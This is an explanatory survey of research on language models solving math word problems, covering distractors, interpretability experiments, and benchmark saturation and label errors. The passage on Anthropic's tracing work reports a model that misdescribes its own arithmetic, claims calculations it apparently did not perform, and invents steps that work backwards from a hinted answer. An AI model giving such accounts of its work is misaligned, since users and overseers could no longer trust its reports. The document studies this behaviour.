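Part of the ambiguity arises because a word problem is a message from one person to another. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* that people write mathematics with intentions that a purely symbolic version loses. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4o pairs of equations with the same content in a different order, asked it to write a word problem for each, and then asked it to recover the equation from the story. GPT-4o recovered the original order 52 percent of the time and the reverse order 0.2 percent of the time, so the stories carried information that the algebra alone didn't.

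In another experiment, four smaller models assigned a higher probability to the natural order of the lines in a proof or rule than to the alternatives in nine cases out of ten. Replacing the variable names with emojis left this preference mostly intact. Boguraev and colleagues suggest treating some apparent brittleness, including the effects of logically unnecessary information, as sensitivity to communication. But their experiments didn't test distractors, and a preference for natural order doesn't show that subtracting small kiwis is sensible.

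School problems follow conventions that mathematics educators call the "rules of the game". Two of these are that every problem has a numerical answer and that the numbers in the text are there to be used. Strohmaier and colleagues distinguish standard problems, which a child can solve by following such rules, from "problematic" ones, which also require thinking about the situation. For example, a problem might ask how many 1-metre planks Steve can saw from four 2.5-metre planks. Dividing the total length of 10 metres by 1 gives 10, but each plank yields only two whole pieces, so the answer is 8. The answer would be 10 if he were filling 1-litre bottles from four 2.5-litre containers of water.

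The best-known example has no answer: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" In a French study from 1980, 78 percent of first- and second-graders combined the numbers into an age, such as 26 + 10 = 36. The children may have known this was absurd and given the kind of answer they thought a teacher wanted.

Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 39 classic problems of this kind and read the answers by hand. GPT-3.5-turbo gave acceptable answers 51 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 80 percent of the time. The models mostly declined to give the captain's age, perhaps because the problem is famous. They did worse when the flaw was less obvious. Across all the nonsensical problems, o3 calculated an answer without comment 29 percent of the time.

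Researchers can also accidentally create nonsensical problems when they alter a story. In a random sample of 100 problems from SVAMP, Strohmaier and colleagues found 9 that made no sense and 17 that were unrealistic. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to 92.4 percent of the SVAMP sample, a lower score than on GSM8K, although GSM8K problems take more steps. In response to one strange problem, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, described this as unusual, and continued.

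A solver who follows the school rules will answer 36 to the captain problem and 185 to the kiwi problem. This makes the two sides of the dispute harder to tell apart. If a model has learned from thousands of textbook problems to use every number, it is both following a real convention and imitating its training data. The important question is whether it can drop the convention when the situation calls for it. Codex mostly couldn't when told it could ignore irrelevant information, and a similar warning helped o1 only a little on the altered puzzles in RoR-Bench.

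### Comparing models with people

Comparisons with people show how hard a problem is, but the evidence on irrelevant information is mixed. According to *Word problems*, a review of research on their difficulty, extra information makes students less accurate because they believe they should use every number. But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found that irrelevant numbers didn't make problems significantly harder for children in grades 3 to 6. The effect probably depends on which clauses are added and what the children have practised.

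Guessing how people would perform is risky. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues tested the common assumption that irrelevant instructions would confuse people, and found that people reliably ignored them.

Adults still make mistakes on easy problems. The Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems* describes a problem that gives the price of gas at ARCO as $1.13 a gallon, which is 5 cents less than at Chevron, and asks for the price of 5 gallons at Chevron. College students were 16 times more likely to get this version wrong than one that said Chevron's gas cost 5 cents more. The word "less" suggests subtraction, but the right answer is 5 × $1.18 = $5.90. The article also describes a 2019 experiment by Gros, Sander and Thibaut in which mathematics experts failed to accept the valid one-step solution 14 − 2 = 12 for almost a quarter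 of the problems about quantities such as marbles.

*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) tested which of children's difficulties language models share. It used newly generated problems and varied one feature at a time:

| Step | Easier for children | Harder for children | Do models share the difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. | Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. | Yes |
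| Planning | Alice gives Bob 3 of her 5 apples. | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice, who has 5. | Yes |
| Calculation | 5 − 3 | 22 − 3, which requires borrowing | No |

Almost all the models, which included Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo, showed the first two effects, and both effects were usually stronger when the models wrote out their steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed the reading effect when the researchers asked it only to correct the problems' grammar. It sometimes changed the harder wording into the easier one, and the researchers had to remove those problems.

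These shared difficulties are mistakes rather than alternative readings, because "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" has only one meaning. An error isn't reasonable just because people make it. But the fact that people make it does count against concluding that a model that makes the same error can't reason, since nobody concludes that about college students who make it.

### What a fair distractor test needs

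A fair test would compare several versions of the same problem. Here are four endings for the sentence about Oliver's Sunday kiwis:

| Added clause | Right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 190 |
| but five of them were a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| but five of his friends were at the beach instead | 190 |
| but he dropped five of them in the river afterwards | 185 |

The clause about the beach is a control. It has as many words as the distractor and contains the same number, but it can't affect the count. If a model loses marks on the control, the extra text or the extra number is enough to cause errors. Any further loss on the clause about small kiwis comes from its apparent relevance. The river clause is included because a model that has learned to ignore every added statement would otherwise get a perfect score.

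People should check each clause before the problems are given to a model, and a second group should then solve them. If nearly everybody fails a question that is supposed to be easy, the question itself is the first thing to suspect. *Can’t help processing numbers with text* shows why both steps matter. Its 63 participants got 35 percent of unsolvable problems wrong, compared with 11.5 percent of solvable ones. They answered only 7 percent of the unsolvable versions of a story about a cinema correctly, and the researchers dropped that story from their analysis.

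The test would also need far more than 117 questions. By the formula above, measuring a drop to within 1 point takes about 1,500 questions if the clause changes the result on 4 percent of them, and more if many of the questions share a template.

The marking also has to allow for a good answer to an unclear question. The 2026 re-run followed the original method and marked only the last number in each response, so a model that answered "190, or 185 without the small ones" would have got no credit, although a careful person might reply that way.

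## Tracing errors inside the model

The steps Llama 3 8B wrote about Oliver's kiwis don't show why it subtracted the five small ones, or whether it had already computed its answer of 185 before it wrote anything. To find out, researchers examine the numbers a model computes internally between receiving a problem and producing a token. Short problems are also convenient for this work.

### Layers, probes and patches

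A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the model's activity at that position. The list passes through a series of layers, 32 in Llama-3 8B and 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and each layer adds something to it. A layer's two main parts are attention, which copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

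If Emma has 5 apples and buys 3, she has 8. If she eats 3 instead, she has 2. The stories differ in one word, so they are a minimal pair.

A linear probe tests whether a layer's activity contains a piece of information, such as whether to add or subtract. A researcher runs thousands of problems through the model, records the activity h at one layer and position, and then looks for weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b positive for addition problems and negative for subtraction problems. If the formula also works on new problems, the information is present and easy to extract, though the model may not use it.

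Activation patching tests whether the model does use it:

1. Run the "buys" problem and save the activity at every layer.
2. Run the "eats" problem, which normally gives 2.
3. Run the "eats" problem again, but at one layer, replace the activity at the final position with the saved activity from the "buys" problem.
4. See how far the answer moves from 2 towards 8.

If D is the score that the model gives to 8 minus the score it gives to 2, then

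patching effect = (D patched − D eats) ÷ (D buys − D eats).

If D is 6 for "buys", −4 for "eats" and 1 after the patch, the effect is 5 ÷ 10, or one half. A patch at the last layer always has an effect of 1, because the activity there already contains the answer. Patching is useful for finding where the effect begins and what information the patch transfers.

Grade-school problems suit both probing and patching. Training a probe requires a label for every example, and in Emma's problem the operation, both numbers and the answer are known. Patching works best with two texts whose tokens line up, such as Emma's problem with "buys" and the same problem with "eats". Because the problem has so few quantities, there are also few possible explanations when the answer changes. It is much harder to see what to patch in the geometry proof, where the fault was a missing argument.

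### One operation, layer by layer

Cheng and colleagues measured how well models formulate and calculate, and also looked for these two skills inside Llama-3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They generated 3,600 problems with one or two operations from 1,200 templates, and had the models answer without writing out steps. They copied activity from a model's run on one problem into its run on another, and also converted the activity at each layer into scores for words, as if that layer were the last.

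In Llama-3 8B, the operation appeared at the final position around layers 13 and 14, where words such as "plus" and "add" scored higher. Attention brought in the numbers at layers 15 and 16. The calculation began around layer 18, mostly in the feed-forward networks.

Their best experiment used two problems that differed in both operation and numbers. One required 5 + 3 = 8 and the other 11 − 7 = 4. They copied activity from the addition problem into the subtraction problem, one layer at a time:

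| Patched layer | Answer that became more likely | What the patch carried across |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 18 | Addition, which the model applied to 11 and 7 |
| 15–16 | 8 | Addition and, increasingly, the numbers 5 and 3 |
| 18 | 8 | Everything needed for the original answer |

To get 18, the model must have combined the operation from one story with the numbers from the other. The patch can't simply have copied an answer, because 18 isn't the answer to either problem.

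The operation could also come from a problem without numbers. When Cheng and colleagues took activity from a problem whose answer was x − y and patched it into one that required 5 + 3, the model's prediction changed from 8 to 2. The patch worked about equally well when the two stories had nothing in common, and it also worked with multiplication and division. A model that relied only on the wording of familiar problems would be unlikely to behave this way.

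The paper reverses the labels on at least one pair of examples. It labels a problem as addition when the problem asks how much space remains on a disk after someone saves photos to it. A few swaps like this would make the measurements noisier, but they couldn't produce such a regular pattern.

The bigger limitation is that the problems are very short. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5 percent of those with two operations, so Cheng and colleagues reported no internal results for it on those problems. The findings describe how a model solves a very short problem without writing out the steps, but models usually show their work when they answer GSM8K questions.

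### What happens while the model writes its steps

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied models that did write out their steps. They replaced stories with short equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, and chose problems the models couldn't easily solve without steps. They trained a separate probe for every layer and position to extract the value of each letter.

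Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, no probe could extract A with more than 26 percent accuracy before the model began to write. For B, which takes only one addition, the best accuracy was 67 percent. While the models were writing, accuracy rose to at least 93 percent for both letters in every model, and to 100 percent in eight of the nine. Kudo and colleagues could also change the final answer by altering the activity at the written steps, but not by altering it at the question.

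This is good evidence that the written steps produced the answer on these problems. It doesn't cover problems that a model can solve without steps, where the steps are most likely to be an explanation added afterwards.

### Four stages in a larger model

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, applied probes and patches to real multi-step problems in Llama-3.3-70B. Their example is a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Qu and Gomes propose that the model solves it in four stages:

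| Stage | Ends at layer | Result for Janet's ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | A stock, two amounts removed, a price; no ducks or Janet |
| Operation planning | 36 | (x − y − z) × u |
| Operand binding | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 |
| Computation | 80 | 18 |

Schema abstraction belongs to reading, and the next two stages divide formulation into choosing the operations and filling in the numbers.

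To find the boundaries, Qu and Gomes compared the model's activity just before the answer across 1,200 problems from *GSM-Symbolic*. At layers 22 and 36, the activity became less alike for problems from different templates but stayed as similar as before for problems from the same template. The model was therefore separating types of problem but not yet individual ones. At layer 40, the activity also began to differ between problems from the same template, as one would expect if it had just begun to reflect their numbers.

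Probes supported three of the four boundaries. Their accuracy at detecting words such as "Janet" and "ducks" fell from 78 percent to near chance at layer 22. Accuracy for the numbers jumped from chance to 77 percent at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer rose from chance at layer 40 to 93 percent at layer 80. High accuracy for the answer is expected at layer 80 because it is the model's last layer.

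Probes revealed nothing new at layer 36. Many equivalent formulas can solve the same problem, so the whole plan has no single correct label, and Qu and Gomes didn't try to probe for it. They used patching instead. They paired problems of the same length, one with a clause that required an extra operation and one with a clause that didn't. Then they replaced the model's activity at every position in one question with its activity from the other.

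Patching early in the network amounts to swapping the questions, so it has its full effect. Once the model has extracted what it needs from a question, changing the question's activity makes little difference. The effect was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36. When the paired problems differed only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39 and dropped to 0.26 at layer 40. The model therefore extracted the operations before the numbers, as Llama-3 8B did on one-step problems.

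Qu and Gomes also gave the model a problem with the extra operation, followed by a written solution that left that operation out. Normally the model would continue the solution. They then patched only the last position of the solution, using activity from the problem for which the solution was complete. The patch had little effect at layer 30 (0.08), but at layer 36 it made the model much more likely to stop and give its answer (0.88).

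The two teams' results for Qwen2.5 14B also agree closely. Cheng and colleagues placed the choice of operation at layers 29 to 32 and the start of the calculation at layer 36. Qu and Gomes placed the end of planning at layer 31 and the arrival of the numbers at layer 37. Because the teams used different problems and partly different methods, their agreement makes this order of events more credible than either study does alone.

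The similarity measurements and the main probes are limited to problems that Llama-3.3-70B solved without writing out its steps. It solved only 24 percent of the problems this way, compared with 95 percent when it wrote the steps out. With written steps, the change at layer 22 remained, but the later changes were less distinct because the numbers and the answer were already in the text.

### Where distractors do their damage

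Qu and Gomes used the four stages to investigate distractors such as Oliver's small kiwis. They made their own distractors, along with neutral clauses to serve as controls, much like the one about Oliver's friends at the beach. One version of the neutral clause contained the same numbers as the distractor and another contained none. These are the percentage points that each addition cost when the models wrote out their steps:

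| Added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral clause, no numbers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral clause, same numbers as the distractor | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Clause that requires an extra step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Distractor | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra text barely reduced accuracy, and extra numbers reduced it somewhat. Most of the drop came from the meaning of the distractors. All three models did better when a clause added steps to the solution than when it only appeared to.

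To find where the errors arose, Qu and Gomes took 346 pairs in which Llama-3.3-70B was right with the neutral clause and wrong with the distractor. They replaced the activity at the distractor question with activity from the neutral one. The replacement had its full effect up to layer 22 and almost none (0.10) by layer 36. By then, the model had selected operations that included the distractor. If it had selected the right operations and only mixed up two numbers, the replacement should have kept working until about layer 40.

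Qu and Gomes next looked for the parts of the model responsible. Attention consists of many units called heads, each of which selects its own information to copy. In each wrong solution, they found the sentence where the model first used a number from the distractor. They then calculated how strongly each head's attention to the distractor had pushed the model towards or away from starting that sentence. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads pushed towards it and 134 pushed away from it.

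To test these heads, they switched them off on 4,752 problems without distractors that the model normally solved, and doubled the heads' output on problems that the model had got wrong because of a distractor.

| Heads | Still correct when switched off | Corrected when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that pushed away from the distractor | 47% | 51% |
| 163 that pushed towards it | 6% | 33% |
| All 297 | 2% | 45% |
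| Random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |

Two people then read samples of 60 wrong solutions without knowing which heads were off. They classified 91 percent as planning failures when all 297 heads were off, compared with 10 percent when the same number of random heads were off. In a planning failure, the model had read the problem correctly but used wrong operations or left some out.

In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles across, so it needs 14 × 398 = 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads turned off, the model worked out the time per mile, multiplied by 42 and got 5,570, a small calculation error. With the planning heads turned off, it also worked out the time per mile, but then answered that the whole city would take 398 minutes.

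### What the heads leave undecided

The experiments show that the 297 heads are necessary for solving these problems. The evidence that the heads specialise in planning is weaker, because the random heads used for comparison came from outside layers 23 to 36. Switching off 297 random heads inside those layers would have been a better control, since that might also have ruined the model's plans.

The result for the 163 heads is also awkward, because they had pushed the model towards the distractor, yet doubling them corrected a third of its mistakes. Qu and Gomes explain that the calculation used to choose the heads covers only their direct effect through the distractor, whereas doubling a head amplifies everything it does. That is reasonable, but it means the labels "towards" and "away" are a poor guide to a head's overall role.

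The 51 percent figure is not quite as high as it sounds, because doubling random heads also fixed 19 percent of the failures, so many of the mistakes were easy to correct. In Qwen2.5 14B, doubling the heads that pushed away from the distractor fixed 26 percent and doubling random heads fixed 21 percent. Each figure has a margin of 8 or 9 points, so there is no clear difference between them. Qu and Gomes report the effect of doubling only on problems that the model had got wrong. A model that had become less likely to use any added clause would do well on those problems, but it would also tend to ignore clauses that affect the answer, such as one saying that Oliver dropped some kiwis in the river.

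A "wrong plan" may not always be wrong. A model that subtracts the small kiwis because it reasonably reads the question as excluding them may well plan the subtraction in the same layers and attention heads as a model that subtracts out of habit. Patching can locate the choice to subtract within the model, but people still have to judge whether the question's wording gave a reason to subtract.

Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three distractor clauses for each template. A person then picked one that didn't affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract, and only a random subset of the finished questions was checked. The neutral clauses rule out length and stray numbers as the main cause of the errors, but some distractors may still have been unfair.

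In a useful next experiment, people would first sort the clauses to separate plain mistakes, such as using Liam's discount, from understandable ones, such as leaving out the donated loaves. Internal evidence could help settle the dispute about irrelevant clauses if the two kinds of error involved different attention heads, but probably not if they involved the same ones.

### How models do the sums

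The calculation stage doesn't resemble school arithmetic either. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Llama-3 8B had learned a general method for completing bare calculations such as 226 − 68 = 158, like subtracting column by column, or had memorised the answers.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. It relies on individual neurons in its feed-forward networks, and they matched 91 percent of the most important ones to a recognisable rule based on a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. When the correct answer is 158, this neuron and others that respond to different patterns together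 give 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the answers right.

A probe could extract the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that calculation starts around layer 18. The layers were similar even though the prompts in the probing study contained no story.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. They suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from what people write but had to find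 its own way of doing it.

This means a reader can find the line with a calculation error and still mistake its cause. Suppose the model's rough estimate had been too low and it had answered 85. A teacher would say that it forgot to carry the 1, but the model had never carried anything, and the error came from the estimate.

### A small model trained only on artificial problems

The models discussed so far learned from vast amounts of text, so nobody knows exactly which problems they had seen. *Physics of Language Models* avoided this uncertainty by training small models, mostly with 12 layers, from scratch on problems that a program generated. The problems involve quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of film studios in a school and the number of backpacks in each studio. The solutions contain only the steps needed for the answer.

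All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 17 + 13 is 30, which becomes 7. In one problem, Central High has 7 film studios with 22 backpacks each, and 7 × 22 = 154 becomes 16.

The models solved about 99 percent of new problems that were as long as the hardest ones in training. Models trained on problems with up to 21 operations still solved 83 to 85 percent of problems with 32. The test problems also had different solution templates from the training problems, so the models couldn't have relied on memorized ones. On ordinary test problems, the models almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need.

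To write the shortest solution, a model has to know which quantities matter before it starts. The researchers checked this with a slightly more flexible kind of linear probe:

- Before the model had seen the question, a probe could tell with at least 98 percent accuracy whether one quantity depended on another.
- After the question, but before the first step, a probe could tell which quantities the answer required, with an accuracy of about 95 percent or more even on the longest problems.
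- During the solution, probes could tell which quantities the model had already calculated and which it could calculate next.

The most relevant finding for diagnosing errors came from a harder test, in which the researchers generated a problem and then asked about a different quantity. The models now sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need. The probe that predicted which quantities were necessary was right less than half the time for these, compared with about 90 percent or more overall. The error was therefore often detectable before the model had written a word, while a person reading the solution would have found only the unnecessary step.

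Depth also affected accuracy. A model with 4 wide layers averaged 68.6 percent across the tests, while one with 20 narrow layers and about half as many parameters averaged 94.0 percent. Within a model, early layers identified necessary quantities close to the question, and later layers identified those further back in the chain. This suggests that the model works backwards from the question, layer by layer.

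These results are compatible with those of Kudo and colleagues, who found that models hadn't worked out the answers before they started writing. A model's plan can include the number of film studios before the model has calculated that there are 7 of them.

### Davis's objection

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, argued that the experiment is almost irrelevant to real word problems. The sentences are close to nonsense. One sets the number of "each The Fresh Market's Ice Cream" equal to 13 more than the difference between two similar quantities. They all follow one pattern and are designed to require almost no common sense. Davis points out that in arithmetic modulo 23, 7 children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies between them. He adds that a network trained only on such sentences isn't a language model.

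Davis accepts one result, that the models learned to write the shortest solutions, and calls it rather interesting. He considers the early planning a necessary consequence, since nobody can reliably leave out unnecessary steps without first knowing which they are. He is also unimpressed that the models learned which quantities depend on which before seeing the question. The researchers said the training data did not require this skill. Davis replies that the models learned to predict every next token, and that knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. This is plausible because the problems contain no circular dependencies, so once A depends on B, no later sentence can make B depend on A.

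Davis objects that the researchers showed what sort of mistakes the models made and roughly when, but never explained why. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the work on distractors. Tracing a failure to the model's planning stage shows where the model went wrong but doesn't explain why the plan was bad.

A later version of *Physics of Language Models*, published at ICLR in 2025, answers some of this without mentioning Davis. It explains that using arithmetic modulo 23 keeps arithmetic errors from being mistaken for reasoning errors, and that the conclusions would hold with 2003 in place of 23. The researchers don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4, but they report that GPT-4 makes similar mistakes.

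The larger modulus doesn't help much, since the count would still return to zero once there were enough cookies. A better defence is that the modulus serves the same purpose as the calculator that Cobbe and colleagues gave their models. Davis had expected a defence like this and asked why, in that case, the researchers had used word problems instead of plain equations. It is a good question, because the models learned to plan through a network of equations written in awkward English.

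The experiment still shows that a small network can learn to plan without copying templates, and Davis concedes that if this system can do something, a large language model might be able to as well. Only experiments on large models can show whether they actually do so on natural stories. The layer-36 results from Llama-3.3-70B are the closest evidence, but they are much less detailed.

### Larger models and harder tasks

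There is limited evidence that some of these accounts apply to other models and tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama-3 70B. Qu and Gomes found their four stages at the same layers on SVAMP, and also tried the probes on questions about fictional family trees, which require several facts but no arithmetic. A probe could identify relation words such as "mother" by layer 22 and the answer by layer 80. It was harder to detect whether a name belonged to the chain of reasoning. Accuracy was at chance until layer 38, rose to 59 percent at layer 39, and reached only 66 percent at the end. Qu and Gomes call this a proof of concept, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

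Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a two-step question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity representing Texas inside the model before it answered Austin. When they replaced that activity with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much the same experiment as replacing addition with subtraction in Emma's problem, except that it involves facts instead of arithmetic.

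The researchers also compared an easy calculation with a hard one. When the model wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it described, finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. These examples suggest that written steps reflect a model's actual computation more reliably on problems within its ability than on harder ones, but two examples from one model can't establish a general rule.

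None of these researchers traced a whole grade-school solution through a model with extended reasoning. This is difficult partly because outsiders can't record the internal activity of models such as GPT-5, and partly because patching usually explains one token at a time. Cheng and colleagues describe extending patching to multi-step reasoning as an ongoing challenge.

Tracing also takes a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what they saw for a prompt of only tens of words, and their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The problem about Janet's ducks is about that long, but the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 37 dice is far longer, at 22,000 tokens.

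## What easy problems still measure when models score near 100 percent

The sixth premise is that models fail grade-school problems often enough for the failures to be worth studying, whether by reading a wrong solution line by line or by tracing it through a model's layers. This was a safe assumption in 2021, but the best models now solve nearly all the problems in GSM8K.

### Five years of scores

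These are typical GSM8K scores from each year. The 2023 and 2024 scores come from CodeSOTA and LMMarketCap, two websites that collect published results.

| Year | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 20.6% |
| 2022 | PaLM 540B | 56.9% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 92% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 95% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 96.8% |
| 2025 | OpenAI o3 (100 problems) | 98.6% |

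Nearly all of the rise came in the first two years. The last three scores are within 4 points of each other, and the testers used different prompts, so the ranking of those three models is weak evidence of which is better at these problems.

Some leading developers stopped publishing GSM8K scores in late 2024. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes this as the usual pattern for a test. Models start below 50 percent and climb to 90 or 95. Researchers then call the test saturated, attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions, and move on to something harder. A blog post with the same title lists OpenAI's o1 and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as releases that left GSM8K out.

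Developers of smaller models still use GSM8K. According to LLM Reference, a site that records where each published score comes from, the company PrismML was reporting a score of 96.06 percent in November 2026 for a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. An easy test is a reasonable first check of whether a compressed model can still do what the full model could.

Vendrow and colleagues object to retiring a test once models score 95 percent, because developers then have no reason to fix the remaining errors. Anyone who wants to rely on a model for simple work needs to know whether those errors come from the model or from mistakes in the test.

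### What broken questions do to a ranking

Suppose that 2 percent of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions are broken, which is about 26 questions. A model's score is then

score = 0.98 × a + 0.02 × b,

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and b is the share of broken ones on which it happens to give the official answer. Two hypothetical models show how b can reverse a ranking:

| | Mistakes on 1,293 sound questions | Matches on 26 broken questions | Score |
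|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 26 | 26 | 98.0% |
| Model D | 13 | 0 | 97.0% |

Model D makes half as many real mistakes but scores a point lower. The example is extreme, since few models would match every faulty answer, but a model can match some of them through contamination or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. Scores also vary by chance. At this level each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a 1-point gap between two models is less than two standard errors of the difference, even if every question is sound.

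Estimates of the share of broken questions vary widely. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the official answers to 1,000 randomly chosen test questions with o3's answers and found 11 wrong official answers and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2 percent in total. Vendrow and colleagues gave several models 300 randomly chosen questions and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected one answer, or 9 percent in total, although their introduction gives 5 percent. Checking against several models flags more questions than checking against one, and the two teams may also have disagreed about what counts as ambiguous. Both methods miss a wrong official answer if every model tested gives the same answer.

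In one question that Vendrow and colleagues removed, ten stalls hold 20 cows each. Mr. Sylas buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls", and the solver must find how many cows are in 8 of the stalls. With twenty stalls, each gets 2 new cows and the answer is 8 × 22 = 176. With ten, each gets 4 and the answer is 8 × 24 = 192. Because the question gives two different numbers of stalls, a wrong answer is not evidence of how well a model reasons.

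Label errors also affect tests outside arithmetic. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well systems identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and found that label errors determined how systems ranked once they scored above 90 percent. When researchers corrected the labels, the leading language models gained ten points and older systems gained much less, so the faulty labels had been hiding how far ahead the best models were.

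### GSM8K without the bad questions

Vendrow and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the 274 questions that remained in their sample and checked every error by hand. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 on the original sample to 5.2 on the corrected one. Faulty questions therefore accounted for about half of the apparent errors, and the rest were real mistakes by the models. On SVAMP, faulty questions accounted for 77 percent of the apparent errors.

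DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one mistake each on the corrected questions, two versions of GPT-4o made four and seven, and Mistral Small made 19. The corrected test separated strong models from weak ones, since a gap between 1 and 19 errors is far too large to be chance. But it was too short to rank the strong models, because a gap between 1 and 3 errors could easily be chance. The group later released GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test set, and announced it in MadryLab's *Platinum Benchmarks*, the project's code repository.

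One of the few errors that remained after the bad questions were removed led to a discovery. The problem asked how many buses a school needs for a field trip if it has 67 classrooms of 66 students and each bus has 6 seats. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, but then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738.

Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems of this kind and found that the mistake was more common when the answer had few divisors. The model made the mistake 20 percent of the time when the answer was a prime number, but it made only five errors on the 274 corrected questions. A high average can hide a weakness on one narrow type of problem. A mistake on an easy question, where the faulty step was obvious, revealed this one.

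### Right once and right every time

Reliability means answering correctly every time, across repeated tries and small changes of wording. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and each try is independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89).

In practice, a model's tries at the same question aren't independent. A model with a 3 percent chance of failing any question and a model that always fails the same 3 questions in every 100 would both score 97 percent on a single try. If all four of four tries had to be right, the first would score 89 percent and the second would still score 97. The difference matters because asking several times and taking the most common answer would fix nearly all of the first model's mistakes and none of the second's.

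Kelly and colleagues measured this on the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They asked every question six times and calculated the chance that four tries picked from the six would all be right. If a model was right five times out of six, for example, there are 15 ways to pick four tries and 5 of them avoid the wrong one, so the question counts as one-third. The middle column here shows what four tries would give if all the questions were equally hard and the tries were independent:

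| | One try | Four in a row, if independent | Four in a row, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 69.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 31.3% | 60.9% |

In all three models, errors clustered heavily on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost as likely to answer a question correctly four times in a row as once, so nearly all of its mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time. Researchers have to ask each question more than once to see this, because a score from a single try can't show it.

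### Humanity's First Exam

The exam also tests whether models can handle small changes to a question. It has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture but need the same skill. To get full credit for a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single tries but averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, ranging from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

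Errors clustered much less within families of four questions than within repeated tries at the same question. If failures on the four questions had been independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4 percent on whole families, close to its actual 80.5. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed on one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

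Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models almost always have the ability to do these tasks but fail to use it consistently. They base this on the leading models solving nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. That standard is lenient, because one success on the easiest of a family's four questions is enough. The conclusion also fits GPT-6.2 Astra poorly, because that model consistently failed particular questions.

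Models from different companies also often failed the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong tries on the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand, so the wording was probably sound, but the variant must have been harder than the questions it was supposed to match.

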